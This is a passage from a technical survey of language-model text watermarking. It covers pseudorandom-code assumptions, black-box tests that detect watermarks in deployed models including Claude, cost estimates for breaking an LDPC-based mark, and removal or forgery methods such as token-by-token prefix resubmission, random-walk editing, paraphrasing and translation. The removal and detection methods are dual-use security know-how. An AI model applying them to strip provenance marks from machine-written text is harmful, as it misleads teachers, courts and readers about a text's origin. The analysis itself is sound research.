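| Huang and colleagues | Subexponential LPN, or LPN and planted XOR | Any edits, at a rate that falls with length | Bits, or a fixed larger alphabet |
| Huang and colleagues | Local weak PRFs | Constant rate of any edits | Grows with λ |

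### Why a PRF is not enough

Christ and colleagues' original watermark works with any PRF, so it needs only one-way functions. The robust codes all need more specific assumptions. In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) prove a result that explains why.

A construction by Ghentiyala and Guruswami shows how much error a PRF-based mark can tolerate. The encoder writes many pairs, each consisting of a random string r and the value F_sk(r), and the detector looks for any pair that still matches. This works if the error rate falls towards zero, however slowly, as the security parameter grows, but it fails if the rate is constant. For example, if each half of a pair has 128 bits and 5% of the bits are wrong, only about one pair in 500,000 survives. Shorter pairs survive more often, but their random strings soon repeat.

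Garg and colleagues show that no *black-box* construction can get around this. Such a construction uses a cryptographic tool only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, and its security proof treats the tool the same way. No construction of this kind can tolerate a constant rate of errors, even random ones. The result covers almost every general-purpose tool in cryptography, including public-key encryption and idealised forms of program obfuscation.

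The proof replaces the tool with a secret random function that the encoder and decoder share. The function only helps if both evaluate it on the same input. The decoder uses some inputs for a noticeable share of all possible received strings. There can't be many of these inputs, so the key could include their outputs. The decoder's other inputs depend sensitively on the string it receives. Random errors almost always change them into inputs the encoder never used, so the decoder could make up their outputs and do about as well.

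The random function can therefore be removed without much harm to the code. The remaining code would be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing time while using only a fixed key, which is impossible.

Under the theorem, pseudorandom codes can still exist, but a robust one has to get its security from a problem with suitable structure. LPN has that structure because noise is already part of the problem. According to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, a second group reached a similar result at about the same time.

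### How well have the assumptions held up?

LPN is the oldest and most studied of these assumptions. Planted XOR is newer, and Christ and Gunn's first version of it was wrong. It stated that the checks would stay hidden in a matrix whose number of columns grew in proportion to n, but an anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that a known theorem ruled this out. Christ and Gunn switched to a narrower matrix, which avoids this problem, and their main results still held.

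The permuted codes conjecture is newer still. It provably follows from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles". There is also a proof that, over alphabets of fixed size, on the order of log n codewords look almost perfectly random even to an observer with unlimited time. But the conjecture concerns far larger numbers of codewords, and it fails in general if the operator leaves out the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise. Over bits, for example, relabelling only flips the same positions every time, so adding two codewords cancels it. Researchers have also refuted the "low-degree conjecture", a broader claim in statistics that resembles this one, though the refutation doesn't carry over directly.

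The schemes from April and May 2026 still rely on LPN, planted XOR, local weak PRFs and permuted codes. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms they did not name, but those weaknesses provide no direct evidence about these problems.

All of these assumptions describe what happens as n grows, so they don't guarantee security at the lengths a chatbot produces. Wang and colleagues have broken the LDPC code at practical sizes without contradicting either LPN or planted XOR.

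## Can outsiders detect these watermarks in practice?

Most of the watermarks described so far have no proof of undetectability, so an outsider may be able to detect them just by sending prompts and studying the answers. For the schemes that do have a proof, the guarantee may be very weak at the length of an ordinary response, and the owner's detector may also fail at that length.

### Testing a model by asking it questions

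*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for someone who can only send prompts and read the responses. The tester can't set the temperature, see the model's probabilities or query an unwatermarked copy. This is less access than the definition of undetectability allows.

Each test looks for a side effect of one family of schemes. In green-list schemes, the favoured words depend only on the last few tokens, so the tester has the model choose one of four fruits to finish a sentence and varies the sentence's opening and ending separately. Each ending is a run of a single digit, which should hardly affect the choice. If one ending pushes the choice the same way whatever the opening, a watermark is a likely cause. The main experiments used ten openings and nine endings, with 100 answers for each pair. To get a p-value, the tester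 shuffles the results 10,000 times and counts how often such a pattern appears by chance.

Some schemes read their hidden numbers from a long secret sequence. To detect one, the tester sends the same story prompt 1,000 times and counts how many different 50-token openings come back. An unmarked model should give 1,000, while a watermarked model whose sequence has only 2,048 starting points should give about 790.

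Schemes such as DiPmark form the third family when they store the contexts they have already marked and leave repeats unmarked. The tester compares the model's choice between two words in a new context with its choice in a stored one. An unmarked model should choose the same way in both cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The prices below are for GPT-4o in November 2024.

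| Family | Queries | Cost | Marks found at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 8,100 | $2.43 | 100% of runs on Mistral 7B, 10–100% on Llama 2 13B |
| Long secret sequence | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% of runs on all seven models |
| Stored contexts | 150 | $0.10 | 12–100% of runs, depending on the model and scheme |

At the same level, the tests flagged unmarked models in at most 3% of runs. The misses were mostly for weaker marks, although on Qwen2 7B the green-list test also missed some stronger settings. The test for stored contexts assumes that the tester knows when the store empties or can force it to empty.

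Simple attempts to hide the watermark didn't help much. The green-list test still worked when the software chose among three keys at random, and it worked on Llama 3 8B when the software left every second response unmarked. Skipping the mark at random tokens, as Piet and colleagues do to restore variety, was more effective. With 2,048 starting points and 5% of tokens skipped, the test didn't detect the watermark in 1,000 responses. At that rate, a 50-token response has only an 8% chance of containing no skipped token, so few responses match word for word, though more queries could make up for this.

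Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no watermark in any of them. None of the companies had said these services were watermarked, so the results are not evidence that the tests can miss a deployed watermark.

SynthID-Text, which Google released after the first version of the study, was a better test case. Under a given key, its tournament favours the same words whenever the same context comes up, so the green-list test applies. On Gemma 7B, which the researchers had watermarked themselves, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000 to three decimal places. The tester needs to know how many tokens of context the watermark uses. The researchers found no watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, consistent with Google's statement that it was watermarking only the Gemini website and app. Testing the website would have meant collecting thousands of answers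 by hand.

These results don't contradict Google's proofs, since the setting in Gemini promises only that each single response has the right distribution.

### An audit of Claude

Anthropic announced in 2026 that its new models carry a version of SynthID-Text, which made it possible to try the green-list test on a commercial model that its maker says is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never detected a watermark. The same test easily detected SynthID-Text on a small open model with similar numbers of answers.

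One possible reason is that the software includes the prompt when it checks for repeated contexts. SynthID-Text doesn't watermark the word after a context that has already appeared in the response. Google's reference code ignores the prompt in this check, but an operator could include it. The test has the model copy a phrase from the prompt and then measures the next word. If the prompt counts, that word is always unmarked, and collecting more answers doesn't help. When Desyatirikov made this change on the open model, the test stopped working even though the watermark was still active elsewhere. Whether Claude's software works this way is unknown.

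Desyatirikov then designed a test in which the model writes the context itself instead of copying it. Each figure in the table is the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest rates at which the model produced its most common word across contexts, after adjusting for differences between sentence openings.

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 (marked) | not retested |
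| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 (unmarked) | 47 (marked) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 (unmarked) | 13 (marked) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 48 (marked) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 39 (marked) |

"Marked" here means that Anthropic listed the model as watermarked at the time. Nobody checked the responses with Anthropic's detector, which Desyatirikov could not access.

The September result for Fable is weak evidence by itself. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some contexts much more often than others, which could create a false pattern. Desyatirikov's plan, fixed before the data came in, required an "inconclusive" verdict in that case. Qwen3 8B, an unmarked open model, also showed a 59-point gap on a similar test, apparently because it associates certain digits with certain fruits.

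Sonnet 5 provides better evidence because it can be compared with itself before and after Anthropic listed it as marked. Its gap grew from 12 to 47 points on identical prompts, and it refused none of them. Largely the same contexts raised or lowered its favourite word as for Fable, as we would expect if the two models share a key. However, the main statistical test for Sonnet 5 gave a p-value of 0.016, which the plan classed as inconclusive. Sonnet 5.5 met the plan's rule for detection. Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change, and Desyatirikov can't explain why.

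Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for the shift in Fable. An outsider can therefore probably detect SynthID-Text in some commercial models, but doing so takes thousands of answers and much more care than the tests on open models suggested. One of Desyatirikov's other test designs passed every check on an open model but flagged Haiku 4.5 before Anthropic had watermarked it.

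### Testing a single text

All of these tests check whether a model is watermarked, so a teacher couldn't use them to tell whether a particular essay came from it. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a way for an accredited auditor to check single texts without the key. The provider gives the auditor a version of the model with a switch that turns the watermark on and off. The auditor collects marked and unmarked samples and judges which set a submitted text resembles more.

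An ordinary outsider has no such switch. The method also can't work efficiently on an undetectable watermark. The definition by Christ and colleagues already lets the distinguisher collect samples from both models, so an auditor who could efficiently learn the difference from samples would break the guarantee.

### How much text does the proof require?

Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test Christ and colleagues' scheme, which they considered not yet practical, mainly because it generates text slowly. They instead tested a variant of Aaronson's rule that borrows an idea from that scheme, marking a token only if the few tokens before it contained enough entropy. Raising the entropy requirement weakened both their test and the owner's detector, but their test lost power faster.

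The original scheme has a similar drawback. We calculate from its proof that, at λ = 120, the scheme guarantees detection of an L-bit text if the text has at least about 692√L bits of empirical entropy.

The most favourable text would be a string of fair coin flips, whose entropy in bits equals its length L. The requirement is then L ≥ 692√L, so L must be at least 692², or about 480,000 bits. At 17 bits per token, that is about 28,000 tokens. The bound on false positives at this length is 480,000 × (4/5)^120, or about one in a million.

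Real text has far less entropy. If each token takes 17 bits to encode but carries only one bit of entropy, the guarantee applies only from about 8.2 million tokens. The false-positive bound grows with length and reaches about one in 3,000 at that point.

These figures are sufficient conditions, and the detector may need much less text. Christ and colleagues chose simple, loose bounds that hold for every model and every text. We can estimate how loose they are by applying the detector's threshold of λ standard deviations directly. At λ = 120, a string of fair coin flips would almost always pass the threshold after about 1,900 tokens instead of 28,000.

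The threshold is also much stricter than an error rate of one in a million requires. At 120 standard deviations, the actual false-positive rate would be around 3 in 10^53. An operator could keep the 120-bit key and seed but set the threshold separately, at about 13 standard deviations, which would keep false positives below one in a million.

| Basis for the estimate at λ = 120 | Tokens needed if all 17 bits are coin flips | Tokens needed at one bit of entropy per token |
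|---|---|---|
| Guarantee in the proof | 28,000 | 8.2 million |
| Same detector, calculated directly | 1,900 | 550,000 |
| Threshold lowered to 13 standard deviations | 47 | 11,600 |

The last two rows include a margin of five standard deviations, so misses are also rarer than one in a million. Lowering the threshold doesn't affect secrecy, because the detector isn't used to generate the text. However, the formal definition of soundness requires the false positive rate to become negligible as λ grows, and a fixed threshold no longer meets that requirement.

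Even the lowest estimate for text with one bit per token is far longer than most chatbot answers. Much of the difficulty comes from the 17-bit encoding, so a shorter code for common tokens would help. Accepting more errors would also help, though an operator who checks millions of essays can't raise the error rate much.

### The cost of breaking the LDPC code

Wang and colleagues calculated how much computation it would take to attack Christ and Gunn's LDPC code at sizes a chatbot could use. They set the codeword length at 2^17 (about 131,000) bits, enough for 4,096 tokens of up to 32 bits each.

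Cryptographers usually aim for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. Wang and colleagues found two ways to detect the watermark with fewer operations. Both start from G, the public matrix that lets anyone embed the mark. One searches G for traces of the secret parity checks and recovers a few of them. The attacker can then test text with those checks, much as the owner does with the full list.

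The other method exploits a flaw in key generation. The software builds most rows of G by adding together a few rows from a small starting set, so two rows sometimes come out identical. The codeword bits at those two positions then have a fixed relationship, apart from noise, and an outsider can check for it.

The cost depends on t, the number of positions in each check:

| t | Wrong bits the code can tolerate | Cost of recovering checks | Cost of using identical rows |
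|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 2^21 | 2^23 |
| 8 | 12% | 2^59 | 2^51 |
| 14 | 7% | 2^100 | 2^94 |

At t = 3, detection takes around 2^22 (about four million) operations, which is trivial for a laptop. At a trillion operations per second, recovering checks would take less than a week at t = 8 but about 40 billion years at t = 14. The code therefore falls short of 128-bit security for every t from 3 to 14, but at t = 14 an outsider could not carry out the attack in practice. Raising t further would leave the code unable to correct enough errors.

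The figures for identical rows include the work of searching through many operators' keys to find a weak one. At t = 3 or 4, nearly every key of this size is weak. At t = 8, only about one in 150 million is, so an attacker targeting one particular company would almost certainly have to use the other method.

Wang and colleagues also state that 128-bit security requires codewords longer than 2^24 (about 16.8 million) bits. This figure comes from a third attack, which removes the watermark instead of detecting it and takes about 2^73 operations at the smaller size. At 32 bits per token, 2^24 bits is more than 520,000 tokens, 16 times the longest model output they considered.

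### If the embedding key stays secret

All three attacks require the public key, G. Christ and Gunn's proof covers outsiders who have G, but a company that marks only its own model's text has no reason to publish it. An outsider would then have only the model's responses, and couldn't start either detection method as Wang and colleagues describe it. Their paper doesn't estimate how much computation detection would take without G.

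Keeping G secret doesn't make a badly chosen code safe. With t = 3, an outsider could in principle try every possible check on a large collection of responses. Identical rows are easier to look for because they involve only two positions, and an 18,432-bit codeword has about 170 million pairs of positions. The outsider would also have to distinguish the code's correlations from those in ordinary language, perhaps by comparing the responses with an unmarked model's. Secrecy probably makes detection much harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

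### A test on a real model

Wang and colleagues also put the watermark into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They believe they were the first to try it on a real language model. Each response had 1,024 tokens, with 18 bits encoding each token, so one codeword of 18,432 bits covered the whole response.

The legitimate detector, which had the secret key, found no watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it recognised 60% of the responses, but the text was hard to read and often switched between languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 the detector did better, but the text was nearly unreadable. A smaller model, Qwen-3B, also produced poor text with this watermark.

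Detection fails at ordinary temperatures because too many bits differ from the codeword for the parity checks to reveal the watermark. With the 17,510 checks in this experiment and t = 3, the proof's cutoff allows about 22% of the bits to be wrong. At temperature 1.8, about 20% were wrong, including the noise that the code adds deliberately. At ordinary temperatures, the model is nearly certain of most bits, and those match the codeword only about half the time. If 45% of the bits were wrong, there would be only about nine fewer failed checks on average than in unmarked text, while chance alone typically shifts the number of failures by about 66.

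The attacks were tested only at temperature 1.8, where the signal was usable. With t = 3, recovering a few secret checks was enough to detect 61% of the marked text, and using identical rows detected all of it, both without false positives. With t = 4, the first method detected 98% of the marked text. The second found a weak key 63% of the time, and with those keys it detected 59% of the marked text but also flagged 10% of the unmarked text.

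The experiment is stronger evidence against the usefulness of this watermark than against its secrecy. Outsiders could detect the watermark in text that no company would want to publish, but at normal settings even the owner couldn't detect it. The experiment also tested only the original method of encoding tokens as bits. Mazor and colleagues designed their later scheme to avoid that method's weakness by applying the code to whole tokens.

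### Proposed repairs

The flaw in key generation is the easiest to fix. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the secret checks at random first and then computing a matrix G that satisfies them. This makes identical rows extremely unlikely. The work needed to generate a key then grows with n³ instead of n², where n is the length of the codeword, but the operator only has to generate the key once.

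Protecting the secret checks requires a larger t, a longer codeword or both. Wang and colleagues estimate that the attack that recovers the checks would take about 2^128 operations with t = 15 and a codeword of 2^20 bits, or with t = 13 and 2^23 bits. The first option would just fit into a response of 32,768 tokens at 32 bits per token. But with those settings, the proof's cutoff allows only about 8% of the bits to be wrong, and the DeepSeek text had 20% wrong even at temperature 1.8. Wang and colleagues have no solution to this conflict for language models and consider the approach more promising for images.

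## Why can a mark that outsiders cannot see still be removed?

Undetectability limits what an observer can learn from a model's responses, but it doesn't stop an editor from changing the words that carry the mark. The editor can do this without knowing where the mark is or that it exists. For example, someone who rewrites a marked essay from memory loses most of the original word choices, and the mark with them.

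An editor can remove a mark they cannot see because a sound detector rejects almost every text that doesn't depend on the key. Such a detector can accept only a tiny share of the good answers to a prompt, so the editor just has to reach another good answer whose wording no longer depends on the key.

Hiding and persistence are separate properties, and existing schemes cover all four combinations:

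| | A few changes can destroy the mark | The mark survives changes to a fixed share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can notice it | A tag appended to the response | Unigram, a green-list scheme with one fixed list |
| No efficient outsider can notice it | Christ and colleagues' seeded scheme | Watermarks built on pseudorandom codes |

A guarantee that a watermark will survive editing can hold even if the editor knows the key. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* proves a simple guarantee of this kind for detectors that add up a score for each token. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 and depends only on the token and the four before it. Replacing one token can then change at most five scores. If a text scores more than 45 points above the threshold, the detector will still flag it after any nine replacements.

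### Removal one token at a time

Christ and colleagues proved that every undetectable watermark is removable if users can fix the start of a response. They call a model *prefix-specifiable* if a user can supply the opening words and get a continuation with the same distribution as if the model had written those words itself. Their theorem concerns a user who repeatedly submits the text so far as the opening of a new response and adds only the first token of the continuation to the text.

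Undetectability implies that such a text is unmarked. If the watermark noticeably changed the probabilities of the first token after some opening, an outsider could efficiently detect it by requesting many continuations of that opening and comparing the first-token counts with the original model's. In the soup example, a hidden mark must therefore leave "hot" as the first word about 50% of the time. First-token probabilities must be nearly unchanged after every other opening too, so the assembled text has almost exactly the distribution of the original model's text, which a sound detector almost never flags.

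In the seeded scheme, the assembled text consists entirely of unmarked openings. With a pseudorandom code, its tokens come from unrelated codewords.

Aaronson's rule would keep its mark here if the software treats the supplied words as context, because each request would then return the same token that one long response would have contained. This repetition also lets outsiders notice the mark, so the rule is not undetectable.

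The theorem is consistent with the proofs that some codes survive editing, because those proofs cover limited changes to a finished response, and this user never has a finished marked response to edit.

The method is expensive for long texts because each request includes everything written so far. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, Christ and colleagues estimated that an 8,000-token response would cost $960.36 this way instead of $0.48. They concluded that the attack was probably impractical for texts of reasonable size. But the extra cost grows with the square of the length, so a 500-token response would have cost only about $3.77 at the same prices, instead of 3 cents.

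The theorem assumes that users can set the opening of a response, and an operator can prevent this by not offering the feature. In 2023, ChatGPT didn't offer it. OpenAI's Playground did, but Christ and colleagues didn't know whether its continuations had exactly the distribution the theorem requires. Users can also ask a model to begin with certain words, and a watermark meant to work for every model has to work for models that comply.

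### An impossibility theorem for strong watermarks

A second theorem doesn't need control of the opening and also covers watermarks that outsiders can detect. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no efficient attacker can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

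- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, when repeated, eventually lead anywhere among the good answers.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay would be satisfied with a different essay that earned the same grade.

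The proof works like shuffling a deck of cards. Suppose someone arranges a deck in an order that only they can recognise. Another person can keep swapping random pairs of cards without knowing that order, and eventually every order becomes about equally likely, however the deck started.

With text, most random changes would make the answer worse, so the attacker uses the judge to reject those and keeps the rest. This produces a random walk among good answers. The second assumption ensures that the walk *mixes*, meaning that after enough steps its position has almost nothing to do with where it began. The final text is then almost independent of the key, and the detector's own false-positive guarantee means that it will probably not flag it. Once the walk has mixed, the probability of success is at least about

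(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)

where ε_pos is the false-positive rate and ε_dist measures how much the final text still depends on the starting one. If both are 1%, the attack succeeds about 98% of the time.

The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, because it only assumes that the walk mixes well among answers of at least median quality, and a marked response has about a 50% chance of being that good. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it guarantees about 45% success. A longer version approaches the full rate by assuming that the walk also mixes well among weaker answers.

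The theorem covers secret-key schemes, even if the detector also receives the prompt and the operator can alter the model's internals. The attacker can be much less capable than the model that wrote the text.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging an answer is usually no harder than writing one. For the second, they point out that watermarking also requires many good answers. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't replace it with another, but the operator can't mark it either. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also imagine a model so capable that a user could add conditions to a prompt until only one good answer remained, which would make marking impossible.

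Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on 200-token continuations that Llama 2 7B generated for news articles. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared each marked original with its edited version. In the last column, −1 means a strong preference for the original and +1 a strong preference for the edited version.

| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
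|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' secret sequence | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

A z-score of 1.6 is far below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. The attack did more than replace the marked text with text from an equally good model, because the model that proposed the edits could not have written articles of this quality by itself. GPT-4 compared that model's own attempts with the marked articles and strongly preferred the marked article in all 40 comparisons.

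None of these three schemes is undetectable. The theorem covers undetectable schemes too, but the experiment doesn't show how many changes they would need.

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text from Llama 3.1 70B, watermarked with green lists or with one of two schemes, SIR and Adaptive, that take the meaning of the preceding text into account.

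To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt and edited one of them up to 1,000 times. They then asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. It answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models answered the rest correctly, so every edited text could be traced to its original response.

This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but weaker evidence that the marks survived, because a story can keep its plot after losing most of its original wording. In the same study, one kind of editing removed the green-list mark from 57% of texts, even though the texts remained traceable. Full mixing is enough to remove a mark, but an attacker may not need it.

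A series of small changes may not be able to turn every good answer into every other. Halfway between two good but very different stories, the text may be an incoherent blend that the judge would reject. The good answers could then fall into separate groups with no path between them. This would break the theorem's assumption, but an attacker only needs to reach one unmarked answer.

The judges were also less reliable than the theorem requires. The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77% when compared with human opinions on 795 edited texts. F1 runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a judge approves bad edits or rejects good ones. These errors can accumulate over hundreds of edits.

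On average, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts. Human reviewers compared a sample of these texts with the originals and found that only about 40% were at least as good. By that estimate, the attacks removed the mark without lowering quality in about 10% of texts on average.

| Scheme | Mark removed, average of seven kinds of editing | Removed with quality preserved, average | Removed with quality preserved, most successful kind |
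|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |

The averages include kinds of editing that hardly ever worked, so an attacker who knew which kind worked best would succeed more often. The study also set a low threshold for detection, two standard deviations above the average unmarked score, which about 2% of unmarked texts would pass. An operator who checks many essays needs a higher threshold, and some of the marks that survived in this study would then go undetected.

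The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of scheme and editing method. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack viable. They did not test any undetectable schemes, and their models are older than those of 2026.

The experiments show that a mark can be much harder to remove than one would expect from the theorem alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't establish how many changes a real text would need.

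### What newer tests found

More recent tests mostly use paraphrasing or translation, which change a text much faster than a long series of small edits. *TANGO* tests a watermark for models that write many tokens in parallel, and *WoE Wrote It?* tests a watermark for models that send each token through only some of their components. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* assesses whether watermarks would be reliable enough to use in court.

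| Work | Watermark | Change to the text | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TANGO* (2026) | TANGO | Translation into Chinese and back | 34% |
| *TANGO* | Green lists | Translation into Chinese and back | 61% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) | Its own scheme, on two models | One paraphrase | 35% and 57% |
| *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) | Green lists and Unigram | One paraphrase | None of those detected before |
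| *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* | SynthID-Text | One paraphrase | 1 of the 59 detected before |

The marks in the forensic experiment were weak even before paraphrasing. The detector caught only 30% of texts marked with green lists and 20% of those marked with SynthID-Text, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues had caught nearly all marked texts with their own settings. So although the forensic results look the most damaging, they provide little evidence about marks that start well above the detection threshold.

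*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) also found almost no watermark signal after paraphrasing. The detector for Aaronson's scheme was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Binoculars, which detects machine writing without a watermark, was still right about 77% of the time on the same texts, so paraphrasing by a machine can remove the mark without making the text look human.

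*Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (Corradetti, 2026) measured how much of the detector's score survived translation into other languages and back. The median was 51% for green lists, 60% for a scheme like Aaronson's and 69% for Unigram. Unigram does best because changing one token doesn't affect the scores of its neighbours.

These figures help explain why the other studies disagree. If translation halves the score, a text that scored 12 falls to 6 and is still detected at a threshold of 4, while one that scored 6 falls to 3 and is not detected. The outcome depends on the mark's initial strength, which depends on the text's length and randomness as well as the scheme.

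How much of the signal survives also depends on where the changes fall. Corradetti proved that, for schemes that use the preceding words to mark each token, the remaining signal is proportional to the number of tokens that survive with their whole context intact. The same number of changes can therefore leave half the signal, a quarter of it or none. Among 95 translations that changed the meaning by about the same amount, the surviving share of the detection score ranged from 29% to almost 100%. The texts came from a very small model, and Corradetti didn't test paraphrasing designed to remove a mark.

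In Corradetti's experiments, translating text into another language and back recovered about 69% of the tokens and much of the signal from the scheme like Aaronson's. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* argues that no distortion-free watermark can survive translation, because translation changes essentially every token. That is plausible for text that stays in the new language.

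Anthropic's account of its own watermark fits this evidence. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but that replacing every word will. It adds that such a text may no longer count as AI-generated, which is a fair point if a person rewrote it but less so if another model did. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates, so outsiders can't tell how much editing the mark withstands.

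None of these tests used an undetectable text watermark. The undetectable watermark that Wang and colleagues tried on a real model was too weak to detect at ordinary sampling temperatures, even with the key and before any editing.

### How much damage can any scheme withstand?

Coding theory limits how much corruption a watermark can survive, and this limit doesn't depend on a quality judge or a random walk. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) examines what share of a marked string an editor can corrupt before no sound detector can recognise it.

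Suppose the string consists of bits and the editor replaces every bit with a fair coin flip. About half the flips match the original, so only about half the bits change. The result is a random string with no connection to the key, so a sound detector must reject it. A detector that could recognise marked strings after slightly more than half the bits had changed would have to accept this one, so no sound detector can tolerate that many changes.

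If each symbol can take q values, a random replacement matches the original with probability 1/q, so the limit is

1 − 1/q

| Possible values of each symbol | Largest share that can change |
|---|---|
| 2 (bits) | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 100,277 (GPT-4's tokens) | 99.999% |

The limit is exact, since Francati and colleagues also give simple codes that work at any lower rate of independent changes. It also means that Christ and Gunn's code, which tolerates random errors in nearly half its bits, can't tolerate a higher rate of them.

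Accepting more false positives doesn't help much. Once the damage exceeds the limit, the detector flags marked strings about as often as random ones, so a detector allowed to wrongly flag 10% of random strings will still miss about 90% of marked ones.

The limit is the same whether the mark is visible or undetectable. The proof relies on a count of changed symbols and on soundness, and it never uses the assumption that codewords look random.

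For whole tokens, the limit hardly matters in practice, because nobody would want a text in which 99.999% of the tokens were random. An editor who wants readable prose has fewer possible edits to choose from, but may also need far fewer of them, because a real detector can fail well below the limit.

In images, ordinary changes can cause enough errors to erase the mark. Francati and colleagues tested an undetectable image watermark based on a pseudorandom code, which stores its codeword in the signs of the hidden numbers from which the model builds a picture. One routine image operation flipped about half of these signs and erased the mark without visibly changing the picture. The researchers note that removing a mark from text typically takes extensive edits that alter the content.

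### What secrecy still contributes

Secrecy can stop an editor from targeting the mark. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes earlier work on the same kind of image watermark, in which researchers exploited patterns in the signs to remove the mark, then proposed a defence that hides those patterns behind a secret transformation. They proved that, with this defence, no efficient editor without access to the detector could do better than adding random noise. The editor could still destroy the mark, but only by damaging the picture more or less blindly.

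The defence depended on keeping the detector's answers from the editor as well as on keeping the key secret, so it failed once an editor could submit a batch of images and study the answers. The 2026 paper responds with a scheme that also uses a fresh transformation for each image.

Harel-Canada and colleagues recorded the detector's score throughout each attack on text, and their results suggest how much feedback might help an attacker. On average, 36% of texts fell below the detection threshold at their lowest point, but only 26% were below it at the end. An editor who could see the scores could have stopped when the score was lowest. These figures predate the human review, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who used the scores to choose each edit, which might have been more effective.

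Without a detector, an editor also cannot confirm that the mark is gone. The impossibility theorem assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many steps the walk needs, but nobody can calculate this for real text, so in practice the editor has to guess when to stop. Stopping too early may leave the mark in place, while continuing takes more work and may make the text worse.

Most people who edit Claude's text cannot check whether the mark survives. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and schools, as well as some businesses. This uncertainty may deter a student who faces serious penalties if the mark survives, but it matters less to someone who publishes thousands of posts and can tolerate a few being detected.

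Keeping the detector secret does not deter an editor who uses the token-by-token method. If the watermark is undetectable and the model accepts any opening text, the theorem guarantees that the result is almost certainly unmarked, so the editor doesn't need a detector to check it.

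## Can others be allowed to check without helping forgers?

When only the operator can run a detector, everyone else has to rely on the operator to check a text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A patient who wants to know whether a machine summarised their medical record would have to send the record to the operator. And if someone accuses the operator's model of writing something harmful, a court would have to trust the operator's own test.

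The operator can publish the key, answer queries about submitted texts, or use a scheme with separate keys for marking and detecting. Most of these options also make it easier to remove or forge the mark.

### Publishing the secret key

Publishing the key preserves the quality of the text but gives up secrecy. In most schemes, it also lets outsiders produce the mark. Fairoze and colleagues warn that attackers could add the mark to large amounts of human writing until nobody trusted the detector. Someone could also mark a text and falsely blame the company's model for it, and the company couldn't clear itself.

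The key also makes a watermark easier to remove. In Christ and Gunn's parity-check code, someone who knows the secret checks can calculate a small set of bit changes that makes the detector miss the watermark. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) note in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that the fraction of bits that must change shrinks towards zero as the codeword grows. The code in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* tolerates some edits even by someone with the key, but that person could still forge the watermark.

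*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measures how much different kinds of detector help an attacker. The researchers watermarked answers of about 360 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, then tried to remove the watermark and to forge it on human-written answers. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in a thousand.

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no answers | Score for every token |
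|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrasing, Aaronson's rule | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words, Aaronson's rule | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
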